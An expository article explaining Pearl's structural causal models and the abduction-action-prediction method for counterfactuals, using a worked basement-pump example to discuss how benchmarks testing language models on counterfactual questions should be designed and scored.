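# Testing Language Models on Counterfactual Questions: Abduction, Action and Prediction

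## Causal models and three kinds of causal question

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Would the patient have lived without the drug? Would the fire have spread if the alarm had worked? Testing how well a language model answers such questions requires examples whose answers nobody can reasonably dispute. Many researchers who write these tests draw on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who represents causal stories as sets of equations.

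Counterfactuals matter most when the question is about a single event. Blame is the clearest example. Pearl explains in the short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* that, under the "but for" test used in civil courts, a defendant caused an injury if the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's action. Diagnosis also involves counterfactuals, since a mechanic who blames a worn belt implies that the engine would have kept running with a sound one. Balke and Pearl's 1994 paper *Counterfactual Probabilities* gives both fault diagnosis and legal liability as reasons for wanting a method of calculating counterfactual probabilities. Accident investigators need counterfactuals too, because they have only one incident to learn from and cannot repeat it with one thing changed.

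### Structural causal models

The method of calculation starts from a structural causal model: a set of variables with an equation for each, which specifies how the variable's value comes about from its causes and from noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U holds the exogenous variables, or noise, whose values come from outside the model. V holds the endogenous variables, whose values come from the model's own equations. F is the collection of equations, one for each endogenous variable, of the form

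v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i (for "parents") stands for the other endogenous variables that enter the equation and u_i for the exogenous ones. P(U) gives a probability to every combination of exogenous values.

A context, also called a "unit" or "situation" in some of the literature, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable causes itself through the others, a context determines everything that happens in a single case, because solving the equations in order gives exactly one value for each variable. The only randomness is in which context holds. Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of the 2009 book *Causality*, traces this picture to Laplace, who thought that the laws of nature were deterministic and that randomness came from ignorance of the starting conditions. Pearl acknowledges that this picture differs from that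 of modern physics, but defends it partly on the grounds that deterministic equations with random inputs are the more general tool, and partly on the grounds that "the probability that B happened because of A" has no definition in a purely probabilistic model.

The person answering a question usually cannot see the context. Which variables count as exogenous and which as endogenous depends on the observer. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patient's DNA, which is hidden background for one physician and ordinary information for another who has access to it.

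In these equations, the right-hand side determines the variable on the left, so moving terms across the equals sign changes the causal meaning even though the algebra remains valid. Without this direction, it would be unclear which equation an intervention should change. In an example from Pearl's chapter, one equation gives the quantity of a product that households buy and another gives the price that manufacturers charge. If a government fixes the price at p0, the equation p = p0 replaces the price equation, and the households' equation stays the same. The notation do(X=x) means setting X to x by intervention. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) distinguishes P(y | X=x), the probability of y after observing that X is x, from P(y | do(X=x)), the probability of y when someone deliberately sets X to x.

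All this assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Pearl concedes that this assumption fails when consumers hoard because they expect price controls to cause shortages. The model then needs further equations for their expectations.

Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in context u when X is set to x. We find it by replacing the equation for X with the constant x, keeping u fixed, and solving for Y. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) defines the sentence "Y would be y had X been x" in context u to mean that Y_x(u) = y.

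### The pump model

Take a basement with a pump in it. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and three of them are exogenous:

- C: there is a storm (probability 1/4).
- A: the operator starts the pump (probability 1/2).
- B: the pump has a faulty seal (probability 1/2).

The three are independent of one another. The endogenous variables have these equations:

- X = A or C. The pump runs if the operator starts it or a storm sets it off.
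- M = X and B. The pump leaks if it runs and its seal is faulty.
- Y = M or C. The floor is wet if the pump leaks or a storm brings water in.

Three yes-or-no exogenous variables give eight possible contexts. The table lists the probability of each context and what happens in it. The last column, Y_0(u), shows what state the floor would be in, in the same context, if somebody had disabled the pump, so that X = 0 regardless of the operator and the weather.

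| A | B | C | Probability | X | M | Y | Y_0(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observational question concerns what to expect of one variable after seeing the value of another. For example, how often is the floor wet on days when the pump did not run? Only the first two rows have X = 0, and the floor is dry in both, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0. A storm always sets the pump off, so if the pump did not run all day, there was no storm, and without a storm or a running pump no water reaches the floor.

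An interventional question is about what to expect if someone sets a variable directly, such as how often the floor will be wet if an engineer disconnects the pump. Disconnecting the pump replaces the equation X = A or C with X = 0. M is then 0 whatever the state of the seal, so Y = M or C reduces to Y = C. The last column of the table has a 1 in the four storm rows, which together have probability 4/16, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 1/4. The probability of a storm is the same as before, because the weather no longer affects whether the pump runs and the pump being off is therefore not evidence about the weather.

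Without intervention, the basement floor is wet on 7 days in 16. Scrapping the pump would lower that to 4 days in 16. A manager reading the logs could easily conclude that scrapping it would end the problem, because the floor was wet on 7 of every 10 days when the pump ran and on none of the days when it did not.

Questions about seeing and doing can even have opposite answers. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues construct a model of a drug that helps people with a natural resistance to some disease and harms everyone else. Only resistant people have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure. Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if no one did, 40 per cent would. The drug looks effective in the first comparison because doctors gave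 it mainly to people who were likely to live anyway.

The third question about the pump is counterfactual. One day the pump ran and the floor was wet. Would the floor have been wet that day if the pump had not run?

The answer is Y_0(u), where u is the actual context that day. Neither of the earlier figures gives it. The 0 describes days when the pump was off without intervention, whereas on this day it was running. The 1/4 is an average over all eight contexts, including some that the day's events rule out. The evidence, a running pump and a wet floor, only partly identifies u.

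Ordinary speakers distinguish revising a belief about what happened from imagining that history had gone differently. Pearl's 2013 introduction illustrates this with a familiar pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In the first, Kennedy's death is taken as fact, so the listener looks for another killer. In the second, the listener imagines events unfolding from some point before the shot, with Oswald not firing, and Kennedy may or may not die.

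### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The first level has expressions such as P(y | x) and the second P(y | do(x)). The third has P(y_x | x', y'), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x' and Y was y'. The disabled pump belongs to the second level and the question about the one wet day to the third. Pearl's running example in *Causality* is a garden sprinkler beside a pavement. The first-level question is whether the pavement will be slippery if we find the sprinkler off, and the second-level question is whether it will be slippery if we make sure the sprinkler is off. The third-level question is whether the pavement would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, given that the sprinkler is in fact on and the pavement is not slippery.

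The levels differ in how much one has to know. Answering questions about association only requires knowing how often each combination of values occurs. For example, a shop can use its sales records to find that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Predicting what happens if the shop doubles its prices also requires some knowledge of what causes what, because customers may behave differently under the new prices. Answering counterfactual questions requires further information about the equations themselves or the distribution of the hidden factors. Someone who can answer questions at the third level can also answer those below it, but the reverse is not true, even for someone who knows the results of every possible experiment.

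The procedure for answering third-level questions has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. It builds on the equation systems that econometricians such as Haavelmo used in the 1940s and on Strotz and Wold's 1960 proposal to represent an intervention by deleting an equation. In the 1990s, Balke and Pearl added the rule that the hidden variables keep the same values in the actual and imagined worlds. *Causality* presents the three steps in their standard form.

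### How researchers test a language model

In a test of this kind, the researcher gives the language model a prompt containing a causal story, the relevant facts and a question. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the researcher's software compares that answer with the correct one. CLadder, a benchmark (a standard collection of test questions) that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, has about 10,000 problems of this type. Each prompt describes in words which variable influences which and gives the probabilities, and a program that does exact causal inference produces the correct answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls this test closed, meaning that the prompt contains everything the inference requires. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs and arithmetic word problems with a hidden quantity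 in them, and gets the correct answers by running the program.

Benchmark makers compute the answers to counterfactual questions partly because nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome. A researcher can look up the boiling point of ethanol, but no archive records what would have happened if a day had gone differently, and human judges may disagree about it. In a model with explicit equations, the answer follows from the equations.

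Generated questions have other advantages, which Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* before criticising CLadder. Questions from a fixed list may appear in a language model's training text, so the model can repeat a remembered answer, whereas a generator can produce new questions whenever a researcher needs them. Older tests also used everyday causal facts, and so mixed up knowledge of causes with reasoning about them. A model that has met the sentence "smoking causes cancer" many thousands of times can agree with it without reasoning, but it has little to remember about an invented pump. However, new questions from an old generator can share phrasing with earlier ones, and Clarke and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the recent success on CLadder, where current models regularly score above 90 per cent.

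The question about the wet floor fits the format well. The prompt would contain the three equations, the three probabilities and the two facts about the day. The checking software would need a single probability, which is easy to work out from the eight rows of the table.

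## Abduction, action and prediction step by step

On the day in question, the pump ran and the floor was wet. Several contexts could have produced these observations. With the pump off, the floor would have been wet in some of them and dry in others. The three-step procedure weights each context by its probability and averages the outcomes.

Let e stand for the evidence. The probability that Y would have been y, had X been x, is

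P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · 1[Y_x(u) = y]

The sum runs over all contexts u. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the contexts in which setting X to x makes Y equal to y. These are the probabilities that the contexts have in the light of the evidence. Pearl develops the formal theory in *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals*, chapter 7 of *Causality*. In the 2013 introduction, Pearl lists the steps like this:

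1. **Abduction.** Update P(u) to P(u | e). A context that would not have produced the evidence drops to zero. Any other context keeps its old probability divided by P(e).
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the probability of Y = y in the changed model, using the updated probabilities from the abduction step.

"Abduction" is an old philosophical term for reasoning from an observation back to whatever would explain it. Balke and Pearl write the three-step calculation as a single fraction. The numerator is the total probability of the noise settings that yield both the observed facts under the original equations and the counterfactual outcome under the changed ones. The denominator is the probability of the observed facts.

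Abduction must come before action because the original equations produced the evidence. Suppose someone switches the pump off first and then takes the wet floor into account. With the pump off, only a storm can wet the floor, so this person concludes that there was certainly a storm and that the floor would certainly have been wet. The mistake is to treat the wet floor as an observation from a day when the pump was off.

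Abduction is easiest when the evidence leaves only one context. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example with numeric rather than yes-or-no variables. The equations are X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, and each noise term follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Each equation contains one unknown, so the noise terms must be 1, 1 and −1. Setting Y to 3 and keeping those values leaves X at 1 and makes Z equal to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

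If we observe Y = 3 in a new case, the expected value of Z is about 4.5, since a high Y suggests a high X. If we instead set Y to 3 in a new case, Z has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. That mean equals the counterfactual answer only by coincidence, so a test that asked only for the expected value of Z would not show whether the answerer had worked out the noise. If the observed Z had been 5, U_Z would be 2 and the counterfactual Z would be 6, while the mean for a new case would still be 3.

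### The pump question solved

The evidence about the pump fits more than one context, so the weights matter here. The last two columns of this table show the calculation.

| A (operator) | B (faulty seal) | C (storm) | Prior probability | Pump ran and floor wet? | Probability given the evidence | Floor with pump disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | No, pump off | 0 | dry |
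| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 | No, pump off | 0 | dry |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | No, floor dry | 0 | dry |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 | Yes | 3/7 | dry |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | Yes | 1/7 | wet |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | Yes | 1/7 | wet |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | Yes | 1/7 | wet |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | Yes | 1/7 | wet |

The prior probabilities of the five contexts that fit the evidence add up to 7/16, and dividing each by 7/16 gives the posterior probabilities in the sixth column. With the pump disabled, the floor is wet in the four storm contexts and dry in the fifth, where the operator started a pump with a bad seal on a calm day. The probability that the floor would have been wet anyway is therefore 4/7, and the probability that the pump made the difference is 3/7.

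The answer therefore depends only on how likely a storm was that day. Before any evidence, the probability is 1/4. Learning that the pump ran raises it to 2/5, since storms set the pump off. Learning that the floor was wet raises it again, to 4/7.

Now suppose somebody looked at the pump that day and saw no leak. The water must then have come from the storm, so the floor would certainly have been wet without the pump. If that person did see a leak, three contexts remain: the calm one, with weight 3, and two stormy ones, with weight 1 each. The answer falls to 2/5, the same as for a day on which we know only that the pump ran. A leak is enough to wet the floor by itself, so once we know about the leak, the wet floor is no longer evidence of a storm.

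### Wrong procedures and their numbers

Several tempting shortcuts give a definite number that is wrong. The table compares them under three states of knowledge about the leak.

| Procedure | Nobody checked for a leak | Leak seen | No leak seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4/7 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Draw fresh contexts after abduction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Count the fitting contexts without weighting them | 4/5 | 2/3 | 1 |
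| Keep M at its actual value after disabling the pump | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Drawing fresh contexts is an error in which the answerer resamples the noise. The answerer may do the abduction correctly, then simulate a new day with the pump off and a new chance of a storm. This answers the interventional question, so the result is 1/4 regardless of what happened on the actual day.

Counting the contexts without weighting them by probability gives a wet floor in four out of five. This is wrong because storms come on only one day in four, which makes the calm context three times as likely as each stormy one. If storms came on half of all days, all eight contexts would be equally likely and 4/5 would be correct. A puzzle in which every hidden variable is a fair coin therefore cannot reveal this mistake.

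In the last row, the answerer disables the pump but leaves the leak in place, although a pump that is off does not leak. In this model the pump can wet the floor only by leaking, so with M frozen, disabling the pump changes nothing and the floor stays wet. The answerer should instead infer from the leak that the seal was faulty and carry that information over. Holding M at its actual value is appropriate for a different question, whether the pump affects the floor in any way other than by leaking. Pearl defines direct effects along these lines, by holding the intermediate variables at the values they would have had without the treatment. In this sense, the pump has no direct effect on the floor.

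Treating "the pump did not run" as one more observation produces no number, because no context has the pump both on and off. Dropping the fact that the pump ran does not help, since the model contains no day with the pump off and a wet floor. Replacing the equation for X removes the contradiction. According to Pearl, Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the same definition of a counterfactual in 1966, but they had no operation for deleting an equation and could not reconcile an observation with a premise that contradicts it.

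The details of a question determine which mistakes it can reveal. When nobody saw a leak, counting contexts and freezing M both give the right answer. A question that asks for a yes or no reveals fewer mistakes than one that asks for a probability. If nobody checked for a leak, the correct answer to "Would the floor probably have been wet?" is yes, and resampling is the only one of the three faulty procedures that gives no. If somebody saw a leak, the correct answer is no, and resampling also gives no.

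### Twin networks

Listing every context is practical with three hidden variables, but thirty yes-or-no variables would give more than a billion contexts. Keeping a separate updated probability for each variable doesn't work either, because evidence makes the hidden variables dependent on one another. The operator, the seal and the storm are independent beforehand, but once we know that the pump ran and the floor was wet, a calm day implies both that the operator started the pump and that the seal was bad. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), a paper on computing counterfactuals with neural networks, identifies the computing resources needed for abduction as the practical weakness of the three-step method.

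The usual way round it is a twin network, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. One writes out the model twice, once for the actual world and once for the imagined one, and lets both copies draw on a single set of noise variables. For the pump, with asterisks marking the imagined copy:

- Actual day: X = A or C, M = X and B, Y = M or C.
- Imagined day: X* = 0, M* = X* and B, Y* = M* or C.

A, B and C appear in both lines without an asterisk because the weather, the seal and the operator's decision are the same in the actual and imagined cases. In this larger model, the counterfactual question is an ordinary conditional probability, P(Y* = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), which is again 4/7. Any standard program for probabilistic networks can compute it without a separate abduction step. The actual floor is evidence about the imagined floor only through the storm, the one variable that both depend on.

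The asterisks also clarify queries that are often written like P(Y=0 | Y=1, do(X=0)). The two Ys belong to different copies of the model, although the expression looks like the probability that Y is 0 given that the same Y is 1.

Habib, Belle and He (2026) work with ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, they object that copying the model into a twin network doubles the size of the program and relies on independence assumptions across the two worlds that nobody can test. Their alternative splits only the variable that the question changes into an observed part and a fixed part. In their experiments, this cut the running time by about 35 per cent.

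### Why hold the noise fixed?

Using the same noise variables for the actual day and its counterfactual version is an assumption. One reason for it is that the question is about one particular day, and the hidden conditions distinguish that day from others. To find out whether the pump is to blame for the wet floor, a manager needs to compare that day with a version of it in which the pump was off. If the weather differed as well, the comparison would no longer isolate the pump. Another reason is that switching off a pump does not change the weather or repair a seal.

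Balke and Pearl make a similar point in terms of time. To decide which facts a counterfactual premise would change, we need to know which things persist, and conditional probabilities such as "Bob comes to nine parties out of ten when Ann does" don't include that information. A model made of equations does, because everything that might make Bob stay away is in its noise terms, and the noise persists.

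Another defence is that the imagined world should differ from the actual one as little as possible. The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its first half is true. Critics questioned what "similar" means, using the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". Most people accept it, yet a world where someone had disconnected the button and no war followed looks much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Pearl replies that disconnecting the button is an extra change the premise does not require. Replacing one equation and leaving the noise alone is the smallest change to the model that makes the premise true.

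In the four storm contexts, however, the imagined day has a storm and an idle pump. The original equations do not allow that combination, because a storm always starts the pump, so keeping the hidden conditions means breaking a causal law.

### Backtracking

Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting conditions settle everything that happens, so if something had gone differently, either a law would have failed or the starting conditions would have been different. Lewis and most philosophers after him took the first option, supposing that a "small miracle" breaks a law just before the event. Pearl also keeps the starting conditions, but deletes an equation instead of supposing a miracle. Some recent philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, prefer to keep the laws and change the starting conditions. This is called backtracking,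 because the reasoner goes back to the causes of the premise and revises them.

In the pump model, backtracking keeps the equation X = A or C, so an idle pump means that there was no storm. A backtracking reader therefore concludes that the floor would certainly have been dry, whereas the interventional reading gives a probability of 4/7 that it would have been wet. Seeing a leak does not change the backtracking answer.

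Backtracking differs from the observational question about days when the pump is off, although both give a probability of 0 here. They give different answers, for example, when the question is whether the seal would have been faulty had the pump not run. The seal is faulty on half of the days when the pump is off, but given a running pump and a wet floor, the probability of a faulty seal is 5/7. A backtracking reader who changes no more than necessary keeps the answer at 5/7, because the operator and the weather are enough to account for the idle pump.

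The causal model does not define "no more than necessary". In the numerical example above, Y can equal 3 under the original equations only if X or U_Y changes. If the whole change is in U_Y, Z equals 3, which is the interventional answer. If it is all in X, Z equals 4, and if it is split evenly, Z equals 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add P_B(u* | u), the probability of an imagined context u* when the actual context is u, which is normally higher for contexts close to the actual one. Their version of the three steps starts with abduction on both contexts at once, so that u fits the evidence and u* fits the premise. It then sums over the possible values of u and predicts the outcome from u* with the equations intact. If the noise in X and the noise in Y are equally free to change, the most likely value of Z is 3.5.

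*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) also distinguishes interventions from changes to the values of exogenous variables. Such a change represents a person who is uncertain about the context and considers what would have happened in a different one.

Backtracking has two drawbacks for testing causal reasoning. It gives no answer when no context makes the premise true, as with a storm with the pump off. Its answers also do not depend on the direction of causation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models with the same noise give identical backtracking answers whenever they assign the same outcome to every context, even if their equations differ. For instance, X may copy the noise and Y copy X, or Y may copy the noise and X copy Y, or both may copy the noise directly. In all three models, the backtracking answer is that Y would have been different if X had been. On the interventional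 reading, that is true only where Y copies X.

Backtracking still suits some purposes well. The philosopher James Woodward, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, regards the two readings as separate tools with different truth conditions and considers backtracking important in diagnosis. Someone reading the pump's log the next morning could reasonably say, "If the pump had been off, there would have been no storm," even though pumps don't affect the weather.

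### How people read the question

If people always used one of these readings, test makers could adopt it. Psychologists have studied this with stories like Pearl's firing squad, which *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) uses. Anne signals, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot would have killed him, and both men always shoot when Anne signals. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? On the interventional reading he would not, because Anne still signals and Chuck still shoots. On the backtracking reading he would, because Bob's not shooting means that Anne gave no signal, so Chuck did not shoot either.

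Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) gave people an abstract version, in which A causes B and C, and B and C each cause D. Participants learned that D had occurred, and most then gave the answers that follow from Pearl's account. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that 80 per cent said D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79 per cent said A would have occurred. With concrete stories in place of letters, the figures were 78 and 81 per cent.

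Later studies got different results. Lance Rips compared two theories in *Two causal theories of counterfactual conditionals* (2010), and in the first three experiments neither correctly predicted what people said about backtracking sentences. Rips and Brian Edwards then asked people about mechanical devices with the structure of the firing squad. In one deterministic device, either B or C alone could run D. When asked what would have happened if B "had not operated", almost all participants said that D would not have operated, which is the backtracking answer. Backtracking was less common when the question said that B "had failed", which suggests a local fault, and when causes only "usually" produced their effects.

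Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions explained the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about D before A, whereas Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most went from A towards D. The team first repeated Rips and Edwards's study with 40 people recruited online, and the average answers to its 72 questions correlated at 0.92 with the originals. They then showed 320 new participants one device each and fixed the order of the questions. Of the 160 who had to consider A first, 36 gave the full backtracking pattern and 42 gave Pearl's. Of the 160 who had to consider D first, 15 gave the full backtracking pattern and 68 gave Pearl's.

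So similar people lean towards one reading or the other depending on whether someone has just drawn their attention to the cause. In both groups, about half the participants gave a set of answers that fits neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think that people work through such questions one component at a time, without checking that the whole imagined situation is consistent.

Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp's *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015) presents a model meant to cover both kinds of judgement. In one example, a smoke alarm goes off when someone cooks bacon. Asked whether the bacon would still have been cooked if the alarm had been silent, a person might imagine that somebody disabled the alarm and say yes, or imagine simply finding the alarm silent and say no. The model allows both answers. It also lets the noise carry over only in part.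 Each hidden variable keeps its actual value with a probability set by a "stability" parameter between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes a fresh value.

For the pump, switched off by intervention, a stability of 1 gives Pearl's 4/7, and a stability of 0 gives the 1/4 that comes from resampling. A stability of 0.5 gives 23/56, or about 41 per cent. Lucas and Kemp ran six new experiments and reanalysed four by Rips, and found that their model matched people's judgements better than several others, including Pearl's and Rips's. On this account, some apparent errors in a test may reflect the ordinary human habit of shifting the imagined case towards a typical one.

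Even so, people do use the facts of the case. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) with 47 New York University students, who learned how four hormones in mice affect one another. The students judged, for example, how likely hormone A is in a mouse without hormone B. Later they saw a particular mouse with all four hormones and judged how likely A would have been if B "had been observed to be absent", a wording that invites backtracking. Of the four models compared, the one in which the particular mouse made no difference fitted the answers worst. About 70 per cent of the students gave answers closest to either Lucas and Kemp's model or a similar one that replaces the stability setting with a short run of mental sampling, although no model captured the full range of answers.

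In his 2013 introduction, Pearl presents the structural model as emulating how people produce and judge counterfactual sentences. But he concedes that the theory's success in the sciences does not prove that it describes human reasoning well, and he calls the evidence on that point "mixed".

### Consequences for an answer key

Suppose a test contains the pump story and asks, "If the pump had not run, would the floor have been wet?" An answer key that accepts only 4/7 marks a careful backtracking reader wrong, and the studies above suggest that many people read such questions this way. An answer of 0 is not clear evidence of a failure of counterfactual reasoning when the question did not say how the pump came to be off.

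The simplest remedy is to state the intervention in the question: "Suppose someone had disconnected the pump that morning." This rules out backtracking, because the story now contains an outside action, but it also does the second of the three steps for the answerer. If the question adds that the weather and the operator's decision were the same as on the actual day, it reveals much of what it was meant to test, which is whether the answerer knows to carry over the hidden conditions. A test maker has to choose how much to spell out, and scores from differently worded tests are not directly comparable. An answer key could instead accept either reading, but it would then also accept 0 from someone who had merely answered the observational question.

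Asking a second question, how likely it is that the seal would have been faulty that day, can tell these cases apart. Someone who follows Pearl's procedure answers 4/7 for the floor and 5/7 for the seal. A backtracking reader who changes as little as possible answers 0 and 5/7, and someone who answers the observational question by mistake gives 0 and 1/2. Resampling the noise gives 1/4 and 1/2. The floor question should come first, because thinking about causes beforehand encouraged backtracking among Gerstenberg and colleagues' participants.

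## What experiments leave open about a single case

The pump story included its equations. The manager of a real basement would have only the logs, and perhaps the results of an experiment in which someone disconnected the pump on randomly chosen days. With enough days of each kind, the manager could learn every observational and interventional probability about the pump and the floor, but many different answers to the question about the one wet day would still be compatible with those probabilities.

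### Three models that fit the same trial

A drug trial shows this in its simplest form. A fair coin decides whether each patient takes the drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and Y = 1 if the patient recovers. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Because a coin assigns the drug, P(Y=1 | X=x) and P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) are both 1/2 for either value of x. At least three models produce these figures:

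- No effect: Y = U, where U is a fair coin. The drug does nothing.
- Flip: Y = U if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U if X = 0. Half the patients recover only with the drug, and the other half only without it.
- Separate coins: Y = U_1 if X = 1, and Y = U_0 if X = 0, where U_1 and U_0 are independent fair coins.

One patient took the drug and recovered. What is the probability that this patient would have recovered without it? In the no-effect model, the recovery implies U = 1, so the patient would have recovered anyway and the probability is 1. In the flip model, the recovery also implies U = 1, but Y would have been 0 without the drug, so the probability is 0. In the separate-coins model, the recovery implies U_1 = 1 and is no evidence about U_0, so the probability is 1/2.

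Bareinboim and colleagues apply the no-effect and flip models to a patient who took the drug and died. Under the no-effect model, the patient would have died anyway, but under the flip model, the drug killed the patient.

Sorting patients by how they would fare with and without the drug makes it clear what the trial leaves open.

| Type of patient | With drug | Without drug | No effect | Flip | Separate coins |
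|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Helped | recovers | does not | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Harmed | does not | recovers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Never recovers | does not | does not | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The recovery rate is the share of "always" plus the share of "helped" with the drug, and the share of "always" plus the share of "harmed" without it. Both rates are 1/2. If t is the share of patients who always recover, then the helped and the harmed each make up 1/2 − t, and the remaining t never recover. Any t from 0 to 1/2 fits the trial. A patient who took the drug and recovered is either "always" or "helped", so the probability that this patient would have recovered without the drug is t divided by 1/2, or 2t, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

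A larger trial would only measure the two recovery rates more precisely. Treating the same patient twice, once with the drug and once without, would show the drug's effect on that patient only if the patient's hidden condition were the same both times, which nobody can check.

Some counterfactual questions do have an answer here. In all three models, half of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, because the coin made the two groups alike. The difficulty starts when the evidence includes the outcome, which the treatment itself affects. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives this as the reason why frequencies alone cannot determine whether one event caused another.

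### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that the problem in this trial arises far more generally, not just with fair coins and a drug that makes no difference on average. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models with finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable causes itself through the others. For almost every such model, there is another with the same answers to all observational and interventional questions but a different answer to at least one counterfactual question. Likewise, observational data do not settle all interventional questions.

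Each model's counterfactual probabilities define a point in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost every" model means all models except a set with volume zero in that space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception.

An exception would be a trial in which every treated patient recovered and no untreated patient did. All patients would then be of the "helped" type, and the trial would settle every question about them. Under the theorem, experiments can also settle some particular counterfactuals, such as the one about the treated group, but not all of them.

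The proof for counterfactuals starts from two contexts in which a variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps the responses with a small probability. In the trial, this means moving one patient in a hundred from "always" to "helped" and one in a hundred from "never" to "harmed". Both recovery rates stay at 1/2, but the drug now makes a difference for more patients.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, extend the result to models with infinitely many variables and show that it holds even when the researcher knows the order in which the variables take their values. They also conclude that no amount of statistical data could verify an assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general.

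### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Experiments can still narrow the range of answers. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that Y would have been 0 had X been 0, given that X and Y were both 1. It is the "but for" test from the courts in the form of a number. With experimental and observational data together, it lies between two limits:

PN ≥ [P(Y=1) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] / P(X=1, Y=1)

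PN ≤ [P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1)

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. Tian and Pearl found the limits by listing the eight combinations of patient type and actual treatment and finding the smallest and largest PN consistent with the data. No tighter limits are possible without further assumptions.

In the trial, P(Y=1) and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) are both 1/2, so the lower limit on PN is 0. The upper limit is (1/2 − 1/4) divided by 1/4, which is 1. The data therefore allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the drug was necessary for this patient's recovery. The no-effect model gives a PN of 0, the flip model gives 1, and the separate-coins model gives 1/2.

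The basement manager could do better, concluding that on a wet day the probability that the pump made the difference is between 3/7 and 6/7. The floor is wet on 7 days in 16 and would be wet on 4 in 16 with the pump disconnected, so the pump made the difference on at least 3 of the 7 wet days. With the pump disconnected, the floor would be dry on 12 days in 16, and on 6 of those 12 the pump is off anyway. That leaves 6 days on which the pump runs and the floor would be dry without it. At most, all 6 are among the 7 wet days, so the upper limit is 6/7.

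The true PN in the pump model is 3/7, the bottom of the range, because a running pump never keeps the floor dry in that model. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity and prove that PN equals the lower limit under it. A PN of 6/7 would require a pump that also drains the basement on some days. The logs and the experiment would give the same results for both pumps, so the manager would have to look inside the pump to tell which kind it is.

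Assuming monotonicity also leaves only the no-effect model for the drug trial. If the drug never prevents a recovery, no patient is harmed. The trial showed equal numbers of helped and harmed patients, so no patient is helped either.

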